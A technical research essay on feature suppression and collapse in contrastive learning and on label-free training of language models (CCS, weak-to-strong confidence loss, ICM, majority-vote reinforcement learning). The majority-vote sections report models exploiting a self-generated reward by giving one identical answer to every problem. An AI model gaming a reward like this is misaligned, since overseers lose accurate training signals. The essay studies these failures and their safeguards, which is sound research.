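*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun et al., 2021) proves that an encoder can minimise the contrastive loss and still suppress a feature, so suppression isn't simply a result of training too briefly. For example, images might vary in two independent ways, hue and the direction of an arrow, each an angle distributed uniformly around a circle. If the embedding is also a point on a circle, an encoder that outputs only the hue has perfect alignment and perfect uniformity, and so does one that outputs only the direction. Both minimise InfoNCE with unlimited negatives. The proof requires that each feature can fill the embedding space by itself, which a feature with only ten values can't do.

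Their experiments don't depend on that assumption. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images with ten possible colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss were better at colour but worse at shape and texture. On photographs with digits pasted over them, encoders with a lower loss recognised the digits better and the objects worse. Wang and Isola's finding that good alignment and uniformity usually go with good accuracy therefore depends on the task tested.

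Lower temperatures and harder negatives improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Robinson and colleagues explain this with another theorem. If all the images in a comparison share a feature, that feature can't help match views, so the encoder that minimises the loss discards it.

To avoid this trade-off, they make the comparisons harder inside the embedding space. They move the partner's embedding a distance $\varepsilon$ away from the view and every negative $\varepsilon$ towards it. This lowers the partner's similarity to the view by $\varepsilon$ and raises each negative's by $\varepsilon$, so features that used to separate the partner from the negatives easily no longer separate them by enough. They minimise the average of this harder loss and the ordinary one, and report less suppression and better results on photographs and medical images.

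Recent work finds suppression outside artificial datasets. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) traces it to the ordinary composition of a real collection of audio training data. Adding data that explicitly described the missing attribute didn't restore it, but changing the structure of the collection did. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a case study in diagnosing a form of leukaemia, defines suppression relative to a list of target features, which someone has to specify. A feature counts as suppressed if no linear function of the embedding reproduces it. This is a stricter test of the encoder than Robinson and colleagues' definition, which counts a feature as suppressed only if it has no effect on the distribution of embeddings.

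### When views overlap enough

Other theorems give conditions under which agreement does produce a useful representation. The shuffling argument doesn't apply to them because they assume that views of different images overlap. HaoChen and colleagues proved one such theorem in 2021, and Saunshi and colleagues restate it. It uses a graph with a point for every possible view, where two views are connected if they could come from the same image. Two photos of dogs may have no view in common but still be connected through crops of other dogs. If connections are dense within each class and rare between classes, an encoder with a low contrastive loss must make the classes linearly separable.

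The bound on the classifier's error has the form

$$c_1\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_{d'+1}} + c_2\frac{d'\,\epsilon}{(\lambda_{d+1}-\lambda_{d'})^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the error in predicting the label from a single view, $\epsilon$ is how far the loss is above its minimum, and $d'$ is any number up to $d$. The $\lambda$s are eigenvalues that measure how hard it is to cut the graph into pieces. If no views overlap, every image is a separate piece, the relevant eigenvalues are zero, and the bound says nothing.

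A little overlap between views of different images doesn't help much. If a classifier identifies a view's source image with 0.5% error, as in the CIFAR-10 test, then $\lambda_{d+1}$ is at most about 0.01 when $d$ is much smaller than the number of images. The first term of the bound is then at least about $100\,c_1\alpha$, so the bound is useful only if single views predict the label almost perfectly.

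Saunshi and colleagues get a better bound by restricting the encoder. In their task with randomly scaled numbers, the scaling acts on a linear encoder as noise that makes up a quarter of each affected number's variance. The eigenvalues for those numbers are therefore 1/4 instead of 0, and a linear encoder must classify well if its loss is close to the lowest that any linear encoder can reach. HaoChen and Ma (2022) extend this kind of analysis in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* and find that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and leaves out many others in the data.

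### When training recovers the underlying factors

Identifiability theorems offer a stronger guarantee than good classification. They assume that a few hidden factors, such as an object's position and the direction of the light, generate each image, and that the image determines the factors. Under these assumptions, they establish when the encoder must recover the factors.

*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result by Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) in which the factors form a point $z$ distributed uniformly over a sphere. The partner view's factors $\tilde z$ have probability density proportional to $e^{\kappa z \cdot \tilde z}$, so nearby points are the most likely, but every point on the sphere is possible. With unlimited negatives, InfoNCE is lowest only when the embeddings imply exactly these probabilities. The embeddings must then preserve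 the distances between factors, so the encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. A shuffled encoder would not minimize the loss, because it would put frequent partners far apart.

The important assumption is that augmentation can turn any image into any other. Real augmentations can't do this. For example, cropping a photograph of a dog never produces a photograph of a cat. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that if augmentation leaves some factors fixed, an encoder that slightly shrinks the varying factors has a lower loss than any encoder that preserves distances. This is because a slight shrinkage brings positive pairs closer together while reducing uniformity by a negligible amount.

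They tested this with three-dimensional points on a sphere and several ways of turning them into observations. The score is the $R^2$ of a linear probe that predicts the true factors.

| Observations | All factors vary | One factor fixed | One fixed, special encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors themselves | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Linear map to 7 dimensions | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Separate patches, each rotated | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
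| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the encoder receives the answer as input, but no linear function can recover it from the embeddings. A likely reason is that only the fixed factor is the same in both views, so the encoder winds the values of that one number around the whole sphere. The embeddings could look perfectly uniform despite this loss.

The special encoders recover the factors because their designers built them to invert the process that made the observations. Architecture can therefore supply the missing information, but only when that process is known, and nobody knows it for photographs. Zaliaduonis and colleagues also tried drawing negatives only from points with the same fixed factor. This brought $R^2$ to between 0.60 and 0.65, but it requires knowing the fixed factor.

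Another theorem assumes that augmentations leave some factors unchanged. According to Zaliaduonis and colleagues, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) prove that contrastive training can recover these unchanged factors as a block, separate from the changed ones but possibly mixed with each other. This is closer to what people want from augmentation if the later task needs only the unchanged factors.

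### Gaussian factors and beyond

LeJEPA has a similar guarantee. Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume that the factors are independent standard Gaussians and that the partner's factors are

$$z^+ = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. If the embeddings agree as closely as possible while following an isotropic Gaussian, they equal the true factors up to a rotation.

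For example, with one factor and $\rho = 0.9$, the factor has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views, but its square has a correlation of only $0.9^2 = 0.81$. At equal variance, the agreement loss is 0.2 for the factor and 0.38 for the square. Any other nonlinear function of the factor also agrees less well across views than the factor itself, so minimizing the loss selects the linear solution.

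Recovering Gaussian factors doesn't require SIGReg. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that SIGReg, VICReg and InfoNCE all recover them almost perfectly in Klindt and colleagues' experiments. It adds that the proof requires the same number of embedding dimensions as factors. Real embeddings usually have far more dimensions, and it is an open question whether the guarantee then holds even approximately.

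The Gaussian assumption matters more than the choice of penalty. When Klindt and colleagues varied the shape of the factors' distribution, all three losses gave the best linear recovery for a Gaussian. They also trained on images of a simulated two-joint arm, where $R^2$ was 0.95 with joint angles drawn from a Gaussian and $\rho = 0.99$. Angles from the arm's actual movements broke several assumptions, because they weren't Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and the angles wrapped around.

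*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to factors such as rotations and viewing directions, which lie on circles, spheres or other curved surfaces. A Gaussian is not always the right target for these factors, and a target with the wrong geometry can force the encoder to distort them. Choosing the right target requires knowing something about the factors in advance.

Even in the ideal Gaussian case, alignment and a Gaussian penalty alone recover the factors only up to a rotation. *DSReg* (2026) therefore aims to recover each factor individually. Liu and colleagues show in *I Act Therefore I Am* that actions can provide the missing information. If an agent's actions change how each factor evolves, and these changes differ enough between factors, the encoder that minimises their loss must give each factor its own dimension. The order and scale of the dimensions remain arbitrary.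 For $d$ factors, the proof needs $2d + 1$ suitable actions, so an arm with two joint angles as its factors would need five. The proof also assumes that every observation reveals the full state, which fails when one object hides another.

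## Agreement-based training of language models compared

Joint-embedding methods reward agreement because labels are expensive. For some questions put to language models, trustworthy labels may not be available at all, because nobody can mark the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate human writing can learn common misconceptions, and that a model trained on human ratings can make errors that the raters miss. Consistency is easier to check, because a program can test for it without an answer key. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true, and ten attempts at the same sum should give the same result.

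Because wrong answers can agree with one another just as correct ones do, an objective that rewards outputs only for agreement can have a useless optimum, as the agreement loss does.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a small probe on the model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the program writes one statement ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". The probe turns the hidden state for each statement into a probability that the statement is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". The loss for the question is

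$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term rewards probabilities that add up to 1, and the second rewards confidence that at least one statement is false.

| Probe's output | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every statement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Every statement is false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Yes" to every question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
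| Correct answers | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term because a probe that always outputs 0.5 minimises the consistency term. A probe that answers "Yes" to every question still has zero loss, but a step before training rules it out. To remove the difference in wording, Burns and colleagues subtract the average hidden state of all "Yes" statements from the hidden state of each one, and do the same for "No" statements. The probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After the subtraction, the weighted sum averages zero in both groups, so $p^+$ can't exceed $p^-$ for every training question.

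Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with their predictions balanced between the two answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. CCS was also robust to misleading prompts. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

### The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training

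*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), whose first author is also Burns, looks at how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the people. It labels a dataset, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. A student that copied the labels exactly would also copy their errors, so the team added a term that rewards the student for agreeing with itself:

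$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ is the student's predicted probability, $\hat f$ is that probability rounded to 0 or 1, and $f_w$ is the weak label. The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students.

The program sets the rounding threshold for each batch so that exactly half the predictions round to 1. If the threshold were fixed at 0.5, a student could minimise the second term by giving every input the same confident answer. With the per-batch threshold, a student whose predictions were all nearly the same would be wrong on half of its own targets, giving a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

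The weak labels already penalize a constant answer, so the threshold isn't the only safeguard. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the weak labels are correct 70% of the time, and $\alpha = 0.75$. With a fixed threshold, the best constant student has a total loss of about 0.38, while a student that always favours the correct answer can reach 0.27. Balancing the batch raises the constant student's loss to 0.69 and leaves the other student's at 0.27. This fits the reported results, where balancing had little effect for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few settings. The team also had poor results with related confidence losses when the classes were unbalanced or the rebalancing was left out.

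Setting the threshold requires knowing how common each answer is. A proportion of one half is right for these datasets because the team balanced them. For other data, the paper recommends estimating the proportion from the weak labels.

The team measured how much the student closed the accuracy gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels. On 22 language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse.

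### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a whole dataset so that the labels fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), scores a set of labels by

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I,$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for label $y_i$ on example $x_i$, and $I$ counts logical contradictions. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it.

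Without $I$, giving every example the same label can score very highly, because a model that has just seen a hundred examples marked "True" will predict "True" for the next. Under the logical rules, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than response B, B can't be better than A.

As written, the penalty is too small to rule out giving every example the same label. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.99 when all the labels are the same and 0.8 when they are all correct. At the usual starting value of $\alpha = 50$, using one label raises the score by $50 \times (\log 0.99 - \log 0.8) \approx 10.7$ points per example. If every comparison appears in both orders, the penalty for marking them all "True" lowers the score by only 1 point per example. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions.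 Their program therefore also repairs contradictions directly, by trying the consistent labels for a conflicting pair and choosing the best.

Without the logical rules, the search almost always ended with the same label for every example on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot responses. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and accuracy there fell only moderately. Even when in place, the rule for TruthfulQA allows every answer to be marked "False", so something else must usually prevent that solution.

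| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels for the first two tasks are the benchmarks' reference answers. For Alpaca, they are judgements from single human annotators, which are noisier. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on ICM labels and used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels. It was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

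### Reinforcement learning from majority votes

Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL* (2025). The model answers a problem many times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Each attempt $y$ earns the reward

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its answer matches the majority,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied the same reward and noted that giving one identical answer to every problem is optimal.

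The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics. With two of the three training sets, majority voting matched the best accuracy reached by training on correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model eventually wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

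He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found this rise and fall with every reward they tested that came from the model's own outputs. They explain the rise as sharpening, in which training amplifies the answers the model is already most likely to give. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time, and each of its wrong answers is rare. On a second problem, it gives the correct answer 10% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. Its average accuracy on the two problems is 30%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each problem, average accuracy rises to 50%, but it never solves the second problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the majority reward drives the model towards its most likely answer whether or not that answer is correct.

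### Why more problems can cause collapse

Sharpening doesn't explain why different problems end up with the same answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation that also accounts for the effect of dataset size. Ding and colleagues had found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but that models consistently exploited the reward when trained on 512 or more.

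In Ding's model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers. Its preference between them is $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is a parameter shared by all the problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of sharing. The preferences change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \eta\left[\frac{F(z_i)}{N} + \lambda^2\,\overline{F}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F$ is the average push towards a problem's current majority answer, and $\overline F$ is its average over all problems. Each problem's own push shrinks as $N$ grows, because training returns to it less often. The shared push doesn't.

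If half the problems lean each way, the shared pushes cancel. But with three attempts per problem, a small imbalance grows as long as the probability of the preferred answer is below about 79%. Sharpening eventually raises the probabilities above that level, but this takes longer when there are more problems. In simulations, collapse began when $\lambda^2 N G$ reached about 2.6, where $G$ measures how far the initial probabilities are from 79%.

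With $\lambda = 0.1$, this gives:

| Initial probability of the preferred answer | Problems needed for collapse |
|---|---|
| 62% | About 500 |
| 73% | About 4,500 |
| Above 79% | No collapse at any number |

Ding also tested a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory ranked the transformer runs by risk fairly well, but its yes-or-no predictions were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Safe dataset sizes vary a lot between settings. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model trained on 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter. Sharing may be stronger in that setup because all the questions used the same ten letters and small set of trainable weights.

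### Which safeguards correspond to which remedies?

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) borrows from joint-embedding training. One version of the method rewords each problem and uses the majority answer to one wording as the label for the other. The paper cites SimCLR and InfoNCE as the inspiration. A second version takes the majority answer from a slowly updated copy of the model, and for this version the paper cites BYOL and DINO.

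Two other safeguards change the majority-vote training itself. Ding adds a bonus for varied answers across a batch. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) blocks gradients through the text of the final answer, so training adjusts only the reasoning before it.

| Method | Degenerate output | Safeguard | Closest remedy for representation collapse | Do the researchers draw the match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
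| CCS | 0.5 for every statement | Confidence term | DINO's sharpening | No |
| CCS | "Yes" to every question | Subtracting each group's average | DINO's centring | No |
| Confidence loss | One confident answer for everything | Half of each batch rounds to 1 | DINOv2's balancing of categories | No |
| ICM | One label for everything | Pairs that can't share a label | Negative pairs | No |
| Majority vote | One answer to every problem | Votes from a fixed checkpoint | Frozen teacher | No |
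| Majority vote | One answer to every problem | Votes from a moving-average teacher | Moving-average target | Yes, Zhang and colleagues |
| Majority vote | One answer to every problem | Votes on a reworded problem | Two views, as in SimCLR | Yes, Zhang and colleagues |
| Majority vote | One answer to every problem | Bonus for varied answers | Variance term | No |
| Majority vote | One answer to every problem | No gradient through the answer | Stop-gradient | No |

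The matches marked "No" are interpretations, and some are looser than others. For example, a stop-gradient holds the target of a network's prediction fixed, while *Don't Peek at the Answer* protects part of the model's own output.

The parallels that Zhang and colleagues draw with SimCLR and BYOL are also incomplete. SimCLR avoids collapse through its negative pairs, but rewording a problem supplies only a second view, with no negatives. A model that answers "7" to every problem also answers "7" to every reworded problem, so it earns the full reward. A moving-average teacher of that model eventually answers "7" too, and BYOL's moving average also failed to prevent collapse without a predictor. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their changes make collapse harder to reach.

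In their experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, both versions trained stably. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rewording version reached 93.7% and the teacher version 92.4%, compared with 89.8% for ordinary majority voting. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, ordinary voting was slightly ahead at 15.8%, compared with 15.1% for the rewording version and 14.5% for the teacher version. The weak-to-strong team, citing self-supervised image methods, had also tried rewarding consistent predictions on reworded inputs and found no improvement.

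Ding's bonus behaves much like VICReg's variance term without the covariance term. It stops the model from favouring one answer overall, but in the transformer the instability moved to another pattern shared across problems, and accuracy still declined.

### An answer has no later decoder

A representation only has to contain useful information, because someone later trains a classifier on it with labels, and that classifier can adapt to rotated embeddings. In agreement-based training of a language model, the output is usually the final answer, and nobody corrects it afterwards.

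CCS is partly an exception. Swapping true and false throughout a consistent probe's answers leaves its loss unchanged but turns 71.2% accuracy into 28.8%. Burns and colleagues score both interpretations and report the higher accuracy, so they use labels to decide which side means "Yes". This takes only one bit of outside information, but that bit can't help if the probe has found a property unrelated to the truth. A model trained on majority votes also can't recover a correct answer that it no longer gives.

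Agreement between attempts is also not a clear warning sign of collapse. After Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its attempts at nearly every problem all gave the same answer, yet its accuracy stayed high. The model could still give different answers to different problems, so its attempts at one problem were like well-aligned views of one image.

### Consistent errors are harder to detect

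A constant answer is easy to detect without labels by counting how often the same answer appears across different problems, just as a standard deviation near zero reveals constant embeddings. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the reward and the model's distance from its starting point both jumped at the moment of collapse.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks, for each problem, the share of attempts that match the leading answer and how often the leading answer changes. These measures can show that a problem's answer is still unsettled, but once an answer has won every vote for several steps, they can't distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one.

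Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a CCS loss of zero. Consistency therefore does not determine which property the probe represents. As with the shuffled embeddings that leave a contrastive loss unchanged, the theorem shows that bad solutions exist, not that training finds them. A linear probe may also be unable to represent most of these properties.

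Farquhar and colleagues tested what probes learn in practice. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts containing film reviews and trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many CCS probes instead detected the added word perfectly, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. In a more realistic test, the prompts stated whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

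Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data, made the same mistakes. The result seems to depend on which property is most prominent in the hidden states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also notes that after CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent property may not be knowledge.

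Wen and colleagues argue that ICM addresses this problem because its labels must also predict one another. This requirement probably excludes many arbitrary properties, and ICM beats CCS by a wide margin. But labels that followed Alice's opinion could also predict one another and satisfy the logical rules. Wen and colleagues found a related limit when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the pretrained model linked the sun to quality.

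### Does pretraining keep models away from collapse?

An image encoder usually starts joint-embedding training with random weights, but a language model has already learned to give different answers to different questions, so the language model may start far from the degenerate solution. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) builds a theory on this idea, treating coherence as a form of regularisation in which the pretrained model determines which sets of answers are plausible.

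The TruthfulQA result supports this, because ICM rarely collapsed to a single label there even without logical rules. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a maths-specialised model trained on maths stayed stable under majority voting. When a general model of the same size was trained on science questions, its reward jumped and then its performance worsened. He et al. also found that the starting model affected when collapse happened more than engineering choices did.

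Pretraining doesn't always prevent collapse, as the Alpaca result shows, and it protects some methods more than others. CCS and ICM keep the model's weights fixed while they search for answers, so the model used to measure consistency doesn't change. In majority-vote training, every update changes the model that produces the next votes, so the target moves, as it does in joint-embedding training without a fixed target.

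Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the original model and stored them, which made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to the ordinary version. Fixed votes can't drift towards one shared answer, but they also can't improve as the model does.

### How much care does collapse need?

Some results support optimism about agreement-based training. ICM comes within about a point of training on reference labels on two benchmarks, and majority voting can match training on correct answers for hundreds of steps. Wrong votes may do less harm than they appear to. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors from voting share a component across a batch. If they don't, many should cancel when training averages over problems. He et al. found that incorrect majority votes could still improve reasoning, and that small datasets avoided collapse even when all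 the model's initial preferences were wrong.

Constant answers arguably deserve less attention here than constant embeddings do in image training, because they are easy to spot, a pretrained model may not approach them during a short run, and the user can stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found a good stopping point using correct answers to 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed collapse, even when they chose that third by how often the model's attempts at each problem agreed, without using labels.

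This argument is weaker for long training on problems that nobody can mark, which these methods were meant for. Finding the best point to stop then requires a substitute for the labelled 1%, and by the time collapse is visible, it may be too late to reverse. In one set of majority-vote runs in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, a bonus for exploring other answers prevented collapse in a model whose answers were still varied, but didn't restore a model that had already collapsed.

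Even with more variety, the most popular answer can still be wrong, so *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers and correct the vote. He and colleagues report early evidence that rewards based on checking an answer keep improving accuracy, without the usual fall, when checking is easier than solving. A program can't check tasks such as judging whether a response is harmless, and Wen and colleagues still want people to confirm that the model interprets the instructions as intended.
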